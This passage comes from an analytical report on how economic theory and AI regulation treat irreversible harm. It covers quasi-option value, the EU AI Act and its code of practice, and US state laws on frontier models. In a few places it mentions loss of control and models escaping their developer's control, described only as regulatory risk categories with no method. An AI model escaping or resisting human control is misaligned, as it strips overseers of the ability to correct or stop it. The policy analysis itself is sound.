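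Irreversibility on its own always favoured caution in their model, but the other effects could outweigh it. For this reason, Gollier and Treich conclude in a later book chapter that the case for keeping more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it fails, for example, when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

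The two-period example still holds despite these results, since it involves a yes-or-no choice and a regulator who cares only about averages. The results matter more when a regulator limits total exposure, for example by capping how many people may use a system whose harms accumulate. In that case, ongoing research alone doesn't justify a stricter limit.

Spending on prevention can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that a society may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but may also want to spend less on pollution controls in case they prove unnecessary, since money spent on an unneeded scrubber can't be recovered. Saphores and Carr found that this tension leaves no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty about the environment is small, but that emissions should fall immediately when it is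 large enough.

The same trade-off applies to the power to withdraw an AI system. In the two-period example, deploying with that power is worth 1.9 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the power is worth buying if it costs less than 1. If a system to track and shut down every copy costs the developer 1.2, deploying is worth only 0.7, so waiting is better. There is also a 90% chance that the developer would never use the shutdown system.

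Money alone may not make withdrawal possible. Gans notes that by the time a harm appears, one way of building AI may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. Gans therefore suggests public funding for alternative designs, even while one design dominates the market. A hospital can more easily stop using a faulty dosing tool if it has another tool, or staff who can still work out doses themselves.

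### Is every decision irreversible?

The theory depends on identifying which decisions are irreversible, but in a sense every loss is irreversible, including one caused by delay. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a plan to drill for oil in Alaska. If the government delays drilling for five years, the oil that would have been available in those years won't be available then.

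One reply is that drilling removes a choice that delay preserves. After the five-year delay, the oil is still in the ground and the company can still drill, but if drilling destroys a pristine area, nobody can later choose to preserve it. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues from this difference that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

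This argument explains why flexibility is valuable, but it doesn't measure how bad a permanent loss is. Sunstein thinks the idea of flexibility best fits climate change, and the idea of an irreplaceable loss best fits species extinction. In the two-period example, the 15 units have to include whatever makes a permanent injury distinctively bad. A regulator who set that figure too low would also get the quasi-option value wrong.

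Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also involves a value judgement. A change can be irreversible in one sense but not in another. For example, nobody can unburn a litre of fuel, but a driver can buy another litre. A company might be technically able to remove an AI system from its accounts department but find this too expensive. A regulator who calls the system's adoption irreversible is judging how much reversal should cost.

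Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a probability of being unable to switch back, so a regulator doesn't have to sort every decision into "reversible" or "irreversible". But someone still has to decide what counts as switching back. As the OECD notes, a new forest may look just like the one people cleared, but its ecology will be different.

### Permanent losses from delay

Delay can itself cause permanent harm. Suppose the medical tool would prevent 20 deaths a year across the 500 hospitals by catching dangerous prescriptions, but might permanently deafen ten patients. If the regulator spends a year testing it, 20 people will die whom the tool would have saved.

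The two-period calculation can include the benefits lost by waiting. If the first-period benefit is 2 units instead of 1, deploying now is worth 1.4 and waiting is still worth 0.9, so the regulator should deploy. It would be a mistake to count permanent losses from using the system but treat all losses from delay as temporary. Permanent losses from delay can be hard to see because no one can identify the patients a missing product would have saved. Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

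A regulator can end a delay at any time and stop further losses, but it can't end the effects of an irreversible release. This is why the benefit of waiting can exceed the immediate losses. The argument is weaker when the opportunity is temporary, as with a model that could help stop a pandemic already under way. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where spending on emissions control may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs during a delay may also be irreversible.

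### Losses with no clear upper limit

In the two-period example, the regulator knows the worst possible loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers cases where we know too little to put narrow bounds on the damage. The probability distribution may then have a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger.

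Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 1 unit, a 1% chance of losing 10, a 0.1% chance of losing 100, and so on. Each possibility adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase in the loss instead made it a hundred times less likely, the possibilities would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would stay below 0.12. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions in which the expected loss grows without limit, as in the first case. Extreme outcomes can then matter more than discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later losses. Unlike the argument from ruin, this argument doesn't require any single loss to be infinite.

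Nordhaus (2009) makes the main criticism in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He argues that these conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations, so the theorem can't show in general that extreme risks should dominate a decision. But he accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distribution. In both cases above, people lose 1 unit equally often. A regulator with records of only those small losses couldn't tell whether the expected loss was about 0.11 or had no limit.

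## Does the EU AI Act ask whether harm can be undone?

A company selling an AI system in the European Union can usually work out the system's risk tier without considering whether the harm it might cause could be undone. The AI Act mentions reversibility in its rules for amending the list of high-risk uses and for reporting incidents, but not in the test for whether a system is high-risk. That test doesn't use probabilities either, so the Act differs from the scores and matrices in which multiplying severity by a low probability hides permanent losses.

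### The text after the 2026 amendments

The Act changed in July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. The law adds two bans, changes which products the Act fully covers, and postpones the duties for high-risk systems (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

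The Omnibus did not amend the definition of risk, the criteria for adding uses to the list, the article on risk management or the deadlines for reporting incidents. Reversibility could therefore matter in the same places as in the original Act.

### The definition of risk and the bans

The definition of risk in Article 3(2) doesn't specify whether severity includes how long a harm lasts. This gap has little effect on the tiers, which don't depend on a calculation of risk. It matters once a system is classed as high-risk, because the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must then manage its risks.

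A provider first has to check whether Article 5 bans its system. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Most of the bans apply to the practice itself and require no proof of harm. For example, a company may not indiscriminately scrape facial images from the internet to build a facial recognition database, even if nobody is harmed.

The bans in Article 5 on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities apply only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article doesn't mention permanence, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines include duration and reversibility among the factors that make a harm significant. A manipulative system that leaves people with lasting injuries is therefore easier to ban than one that upsets them for a day. But harm that hasn't happened yet must still be reasonably likely for the bans to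 apply, so a small chance of permanent harm would probably not be enough to trigger them.

Police who want to use live facial recognition in public under an exception to the AI Act's ban must consider both the harm they hope to prevent and the consequences for people's rights. For each, the listed factors are seriousness, probability and scale, but not reversibility.

The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They also cover an image generator built for other purposes if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. As with leaked personal data, victims can rarely get the copies back, but the bans don't depend on whether the harm is permanent.

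### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system that Article 5 does not ban can be classified as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if other EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

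For products, the Omnibus counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider doesn't have to estimate how likely a failure is or whether the resulting injuries would heal.

For listed uses, the provider has to compare the system's intended purpose with the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the intended purpose the only relevant factor. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the purpose, so it doesn't change the tier. By the same reasoning, a government's benefits software would still be high-risk even with a fast appeals process.

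The draft covers consequences in more detail for critical infrastructure. A system is high-risk there only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, so that its failure could lead to physical harm to people or property. Software that detects overweight vehicles on weak bridges meets this test because a bridge might collapse if the software failed. Software that only analyses traffic to improve its flow does not, because traffic can run without it. Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. These tests depend on whether physical harm could happen, not on how long it would last.

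Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. A provider can use the exemption if its system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
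- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files for someone who will assess them.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate someone's circumstances or behaviour.

The exemption is meant for systems that have little influence on the final decision. According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the conditions may count as posing no significant risk of harm, with "no separate or independent assessment" of whether it does. The draft gives two examples of narrow procedural tasks: sorting school applications by grade, and scanning and filing visa documents. A family may be able to correct a school application mistake within weeks, but a lost visa document could separate a family for years. Both systems can still qualify because the exemption depends on the system's role in the decision, not on what is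 at stake.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not seem to have done so as of early December.

### The clause on reversibility

Recoverability is an explicit factor in Article 7, which lets the Commission change Annex III without a full new law. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria when judging that risk.

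One criterion, in Article 7(2)(i), is how far the outcome of using an AI system is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it. But the same clause says that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

That addition fixes the answer in advance, because the Commission uses the criteria to judge risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the addition covers all such harms. Suppose officials are comparing two proposed entries for the list. One system sometimes wrongly refuses a housing allowance, which a caseworker can correct within a week, and the other sometimes causes a permanent injury. Officials must treat both outcomes as not easily reversible, so this criterion gives them no reason to consider the injury worse.

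The rule protects people by preventing a supplier from arguing that its system doesn't belong on the list because officials can reverse every decision it makes. An official can change a refusal in a database in seconds, but a late correction would not give back a home that a family had lost in the meantime.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal barred officials from treating an outcome as easily reversible only if it affected health or safety. They could have treated a refused allowance as easily reversible, but not an injury. The final text extends the rule to fundamental rights, which gives more protection to people whose rights a system violates but removes that distinction. Neither version separates injuries that heal from permanent ones.

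An outcome that is not "easily" reversible may be reversible with effort or not reversible at all. The Commission could record which, but Article 7 doesn't require it to. Article 7 also gives the eleven criteria no weights, so even if the Commission recorded that a harm was permanent, it could decide that other criteria mattered more.

Permanence could also affect the decision through other criteria. The Commission has to consider the intensity of a harm, which could include how long it lasts. It must also consider whether existing EU law gives victims effective redress, which in the Future of Life Institute text excludes claims for damages. A right to have a wrong decision corrected, which can undo a loss, may therefore count in a system's favour, but a right to sue for money, which only compensates for the loss, does not.

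Two more criteria affect how the Commission treats rare harms. It must consider how widely people use a system or are likely to, which lets officials account for small risks that add up across many users. It must also consider whether the system has already caused harm or raised significant concerns about the likelihood of harm, as shown, for example, by reports to authorities. The second criterion favours harms that have already been documented, whereas a harm expected once in fifty years may have produced no reports.

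The same eleven criteria apply when the Commission wants to remove a use from the list. The Commission would struggle to justify removing benefits assessment by arguing that governments had become good at correcting mistakes, because the reversibility clause rules out treating those mistakes as easy to reverse.

A new use must also fall within an area already on the list, however permanent the harm it could cause. Suppose a company sells software for designing proteins, which a malicious user could use to make a virus more dangerous. This use doesn't belong to any of the eight areas, so the Commission could not add it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to amend the Act. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, but software built only to design proteins may not count as such a model.

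### Duties after classification

Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't require providers to rate separately whether a harm would be permanent. One provider could count permanence as part of severity, while another with a similar product could leave it out.

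Some features of Article 9 still suit permanent harms because they favour prevention over repair. Providers must first try to remove or reduce a risk through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. They may rely on controls for the remaining risk, and on instructions and training for users, only after that.

Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets beforehand. Suppose the provider of the medical tool accepts up to one dangerous dose in 10,000 test cases. A tool that deafens one patient in 100,000 would meet that threshold, and a test of 10,000 cases would miss the problem about 90% of the time. The provider could set a stricter threshold for permanent injuries, but it would need evidence beyond this test to show that the tool met it.

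An official technical standard could require providers to consider whether a harm would be permanent. Providers that follow such a standard can presume they comply with the part of the Act it covers. However, European Parliament Research reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The rest were still in development, and the standards body had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

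Under the Omnibus, Article 9 also applies to fewer products. The Future of Life Institute text moves machinery to a group of products that most of the Act's requirements don't cover directly. For other regulated products, including medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection and the Act's duties can be limited. Whether a manufacturer has to consider the permanence of harm may then depend more on product law than on the AI Act.

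Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override or reverse an output. This helps if someone notices a mistake in time. For example, a pharmacist can cancel a harmful dose recommended by the system before a nurse gives it, but cancelling the recommendation afterwards won't undo the patient's injury.

Public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that use AI for credit scoring, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Before using a listed high-risk system for the first time, they have to describe:

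- how they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it may affect
- which specific harms are likely to affect those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how they will handle complaints

The last item comes closest to addressing whether harm can be undone. A welfare office has to explain how people can complain, but not whether a successful complaint would restore what they lost. The requirement to describe "likely" harms also gives officials a reason to leave out rare ones. The Commission's AI Office could fill these gaps fairly easily. Article 27 requires it to prepare a questionnaire for these assessments, and it could include a question about which harms the welfare office would be unable to put right.

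### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline depends on what happened and, for certain incidents, on whether the harm can be undone. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets similar deadlines for the most capable ones.

| Serious incident | Deadline in the Act | Deadline in the code |
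|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The Act requires providers to report as soon as they establish that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. They can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

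A provider has ten days to report a death but only two to report damage to a power network. The deadlines probably reflect how urgently authorities need to act more than how bad the harm is, since a failure in one network may soon spread to others. But the word "irreversible" fits this purpose badly. If an AI system shuts down a region's electricity for three days, engineers can restore the supply, so the incident may not qualify for the two-day deadline, even though authorities would want to know about it at once. The provider also may not know within two days of an accident whether the damage is permanent.

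The deadlines for injuries do not depend on whether the injury is permanent. A patient who loses their hearing for life and one who recovers after months in hospital have both suffered serious harm to health, so the general 15-day deadline applies to both.

Reporting harm to authorities can help prevent further harm, because the Commission can use the reports as evidence when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. But a report can't undo the harm that triggered it, and for a rare permanent harm, the first report may come only after many people have died.

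### The benefits tool and the medical tool

The benefits-triage tool, which flags welfare applications for closer review, would almost certainly be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. If the tool only flagged incomplete forms, it might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. But a tool that flags applicants as suspicious profiles them by evaluating their circumstances or reliability, so it can't qualify, even though a caseworker can correct most of its mistakes.

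The medical tool can destroy a patient's hearing by recommending too high a dose. It would be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Its class under medical device law depends partly on whether its errors could cause irreversible harm, but the AI Act requires only that the class be high enough to need that assessment. Dosing software whose worst error causes a day of nausea would be in the same AI Act tier if it also needed an outside assessment.

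The two tools share a tier, but their duties differ:

| | Benefits tool | Medical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reason it is high-risk | Use listed in Annex III | Product that needs an outside assessment |
| High-risk duties start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Who checks compliance before sale | The provider | An outside assessor |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Yes, by the welfare office | No |
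| Where reports of injuries go | Not applicable to payment delays | Authorities under medical device law |

The medical tool gets the more independent check, which makes sense for a product that can cause permanent injury. But that check comes from medical device law, not from any test in the AI Act of whether harm can be undone. Only the benefits tool's user must complete an assessment that includes planning for complaints, which suits a tool that mostly delays payments.

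A tool already in use when the Act's high-risk duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older version of the medical tool without those duties ever applying to it, though medical device law would still apply.

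### Is the Act really based on risk?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act is really risk-based. Its critics argue that legislators chose the high-risk uses through political compromise, with little evidence about how often AI systems cause harm. They also object that a system can be classified as high-risk because of the sector it is used in, even if it poses little danger, and that the Act gives too little weight to the benefits of AI. They would prefer the Commission to use evidence, weigh benefits against risks, and consider more systems case by case.

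More evidence would probably improve the list for frequent harms, but it could make the list worse for rare, permanent ones if the Commission removed uses because nobody could point to past cases. The criticism about benefits is stronger, because keeping a useful medical system off the market can also lead to deaths. The Commission already has to consider benefits when it adds a use to Annex III, but as one of eleven criteria rather than as a separate test.

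Another criticism is that risk is the wrong way to think about fundamental rights. On this view, an authority either violates a person's rights or doesn't, and nobody should rank violations by seriousness. This would help justify the clause on reversibility in Article 7, since a wrongful refusal is still a violation after an official corrects it. But authorities still have to decide which systems to inspect first, and they have good reason to start with those whose victims can never recover.

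Other scholars defend the Act as a mixture of precaution and proportionality. They interpret the bans as precautions against intolerable harms. For high-risk systems, they compare Article 9 with a safety engineering principle that companies should reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. This leaves room to demand more protection against permanent injuries. But a provider who weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents has to estimate how likely the harm is, so small probabilities remain a problem after a system has been classified.

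In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, the legal scholar Gil Gasiola describes the Act's risk tiers as the result of an abstract, top-down assessment. Legislators judged kinds of use in advance, and providers only have to find the right category. Gasiola argues that the Commission's usual picture of a four-level pyramid misrepresents this process. For example, the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot can apply alongside the high-risk duties, so it isn't a separate level. Gasiola proposes a diagram of yes-or-no questions instead.

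This way of classifying systems has an advantage for rare, permanent harms because a provider can't move a listed system into a lower tier by estimating that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, and regulators don't have to prove the estimate wrong. The complaint that multiplying by a small probability hides permanent harm therefore doesn't apply to the Act's high-risk test.

The disadvantage is that the list protects people only from harms that lawmakers considered. The medical tool would be high-risk even if it deafened only one patient in a billion, while the protein-design software would stay outside the high-risk tier even if it had a one-in-ten chance of causing a pandemic.

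## What happens to irreversibility in the rules for the most capable models?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities. A code of practice sets out one way for providers of these models to comply. When a provider decides which risks to examine under the code, it considers whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The code does not require the answer to affect whether the provider may release the model.

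The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a provider who follows the code complies with the Act. The Commission also uses the code to help judge companies that haven't signed, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 basic calculations, so the amount of computation used in training usually determines which models face these duties.

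### Identifying the risks

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with systemic risk. Under Measure 2.1, every provider must include four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
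- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It analyses the nature and sources of each and then decides which are systemic.

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics and six contributing ones to guide that decision. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and customers that rely on the model. The contributing characteristics include how fast a risk develops, whether it can set off further risks, and whether it is "difficult or impossible to reverse". This last characteristic covers lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to undo, and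 changes that nobody could ever undo.

This clause is more useful than the AI Act's clause on amending the high-risk list, which treats every harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as not easily reversible. A provider using the code can distinguish temporary harm from lasting harm. However, the clause gives the same label to damage repairable only at enormous expense and to irreparable damage.

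The code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much each counts. Permanence alone can't make a risk systemic. If a chatbot's bad advice led one user to lose a kidney, the harm would be permanent, but it wouldn't spread at scale. Other laws cover individual injuries, so this limit is reasonable.

The four specified risks don't go through this analysis. The drafters considered the characteristics in Appendix 1.2 when they chose the four, so they may have included loss of control partly because its harm could be permanent. But for these risks, a provider doesn't have to consider whether people could recover from the harm its own model might cause.

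### Estimating probability and severity

The provider next writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and models how the scenarios could unfold. The code defines this modelling as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. A provider could therefore describe in detail how an attacker would release a pathogen, but leave out what would happen to the survivors over the following decade.

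Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the "probability and severity of harm". It doesn't require a separate estimate of recoverability, and the code doesn't specify whether severity includes it. Appendix 1 contains the clause on reversibility, but under a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation), readers should resolve doubts about that appendix in light of probability and severity.

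Providers can express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and they don't have to use numbers. One of the code's examples pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and another pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A provider could give permanent harms a higher severity rating in either format. But someone who saw only "unlikely, high impact" couldn't tell whether the provider had done that, or whether the victims would recover.

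The provider must consider what it learned when identifying the risk, so it couldn't properly ignore a finding that a harm was irreversible. But it could consider the finding and still leave the severity rating unchanged.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk, usually in the form of tiers. Providers must define these tiers by what a model can do, and may also use what it tends to do, estimates of risk, or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

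The same capability can lead to both recoverable and permanent harm. Suppose a tier covers any model that can break into a hospital's network without human help. One attacker might use the model to lock the hospital's records, which staff then restore from a backup. Another might use it to change the settings on medical equipment and kill patients. The model belongs in the same tier in both cases, which is sensible because the provider can't know who will misuse it. But the possibility of deaths is a reason to start the tier at a lower level of capability, and the code leaves that choice to the provider.

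The table shows what happens to a finding that a harm is irreversible.

| Step | What the provider must produce | Role of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A list of systemic risks | One of six contributing characteristics, for risks other than the four specified ones |
| Estimation | Probability and severity | Background information, with no separate estimate |
| Acceptance | Tiers based on capabilities, or other criteria for some risks | Background information, or part of an optional metric |

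The provider must also take the earlier information into account at the last step, and must justify its tiers. The finding can therefore inform the decision about release, but no rule requires the provider to change a rating, a tier or the decision because of it.

Providers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. As CSET points out, setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for them to relax their standards just before a release. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office still has to enforce the rules partly by the providers' own definitions. Providers don't have to disclose that they made choices about matters such as what counts as "safe" or when to stop testing. Whether to count permanence as part of severity is another such choice.

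The AI Office could ask a provider which of its risks it considers irreversible and how that affected its risk tiers. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

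### Protection against unlikely harms

The code does more about rare, permanent harms than its treatment of reversibility suggests. Mass-casualty weapons and loss of control are among the clearest examples of such harms, and a provider can't leave them out even if they seem unlikely. The provider must also define capability tiers for all four specified risks, but can use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

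If tiers depend only on capability, a low estimate of the chance of disaster can't move a model into a lower tier, as with the Act's list of high-risk uses. The option to include risk estimates could weaken this protection. For example, if a provider defined its top tier as a dangerous ability combined with at least a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, a low estimate would keep a very capable model out of that tier. Estimates could also help if the provider used them to move models with potentially permanent effects into a higher tier.

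Providers must also apply their criteria with a safety margin. Suppose a provider believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test of biological skills. If the test might understate the model's ability by 15 points, the provider should act when the score reaches 45%. The code requires the margin to cover uncertainties such as later improvements in the model, weak testing, and users who bypass the safeguards.

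These uncertainties all concern how wrong an assessment could be, not how much damage a mistake would do or whether anyone could repair it. A 15-point margin might be enough for a model that helps with fraud, if banks can refund the victims, but too small for one that helps with a lethal virus. But the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so the AI Office could argue that irreversible harms need a wider one. This is probably the easiest way to give permanence more weight without rewriting the code.

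Another recital invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. Providers should therefore consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This may add a new danger to the list earlier, but it doesn't require stricter tiers for permanent dangers.

### Withdrawing a model

The code deals more directly with reversing a provider's decision to release a model. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. This can work while the model runs on the provider's servers. But if the provider has published the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people who downloaded them can keep using their copies.

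The code's examples of safeguards include giving access only to vetted users at first, expanding access as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the parameters initially. These safeguards have quasi-option value, since the provider can still stop if it learns of a danger. But they are only examples, so a provider that finds the risks acceptable may publish the parameters on the first day, which ends its duty to protect them from theft.

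The code lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk, which gives providers reasons to be more cautious with a downloadable model. But it doesn't require a larger safety margin for a release that can't be undone.

### Catastrophic risk in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. The laws apply to companies whose models used more than 10^26 calculations in training, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have more duties. The size of the potential harm determines which risks a company has to manage and report, but not whether the laws apply to it or whether it has the extra duties.

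California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

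- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. New York replaced an earlier version of its law to bring it closer to California's.

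| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | March 2026 (final version) | July 2026 |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding lost share value | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duration or recovery in the definition | No | No | No |

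The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although large developers in Illinois don't need a framework until 2028. All three laws may be short-lived, because Senate negotiators have drafted a federal bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Because the definitions don't mention recovery, an incident that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold even if they all recovered within a year, while one that permanently blinded 50 people would not. Property damage would count only if the loss came to more than $1 billion, whether a fire destroyed a replaceable factory or the only copies of a community's oldest manuscripts.

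The definitions also set no minimum probability, which makes it easier for them to cover rare harms. An earlier version of New York's bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording could have excluded almost any rare catastrophe. The current laws instead require a "foreseeable and material" risk, but they don't define "material", so a company could still argue that a 1-in-100,000 chance is too small to count.

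### Losses that build up slowly

An earlier draft of SB 53 set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. It covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law halved the threshold and kept only "single incident". It therefore covers smaller disasters, but may exclude harm from a long series of events.

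Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and steals $5 million from each of 300 companies over two years, for a total of $1.5 billion. A court could have treated the thefts as one scheme under the draft, but under the final wording they look more like 300 incidents, each far below the threshold. The laws don't define "incident", so a court might still combine them, but a company writing its framework can't rely on that.

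After thirty years, the medical tool would have deafened about 300 patients, six times the number in the definition, but never more than a few at once. These permanent injuries therefore wouldn't meet the same condition, even if a company built the tool on one of the most advanced models. They also don't result from any of the three kinds of conduct on the list.

Some slow losses involve neither injuries nor property. If people gradually stopped using a minority language because AI systems worked badly in it, the loss could be permanent, but it would not count under the state laws. The EU code at least lets a provider consider such a loss as a risk to society as a whole.

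A narrow definition has advantages. A company can prepare for a weapon attack more easily than for every gradual change its products might contribute to, and other laws already deal with fraud and unsafe medical products. But these definitions may be hard to correct. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the list of definitions it must review doesn't include "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, by contrast, the responsible agencies can recommend any change to the law in their regular reports.

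The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' general approach, arguing that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three laws let developers set their own capability thresholds. A company could set stricter thresholds for irreversible harms, but it would then have to follow them. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that never mentions irreversibility avoids that risk, so the penalties may discourage companies from committing to stricter thresholds.

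### The general-purpose model

The EU code lists biological and chemical weapons among its specified risks, so the provider of the third hypothetical system, the general-purpose model, must assess the danger of a mass-casualty attack. The provider must test the model with methods at least as good as those a real attacker would use to draw out its abilities, and must normally involve independent evaluators.

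Suppose the tests show that the model can help a trained biologist recreate a known virus, which puts the model in the second of the provider's three capability tiers. One expert estimates the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in a million. If the tiers depend only on capability, the model stays in the second tier whichever expert is right. If that tier covers help with any virus, the model would also stay there if the virus caused only a week of fever. Leaving out recoverability makes little difference for this danger, because the code already requires the provider to take it seriously.

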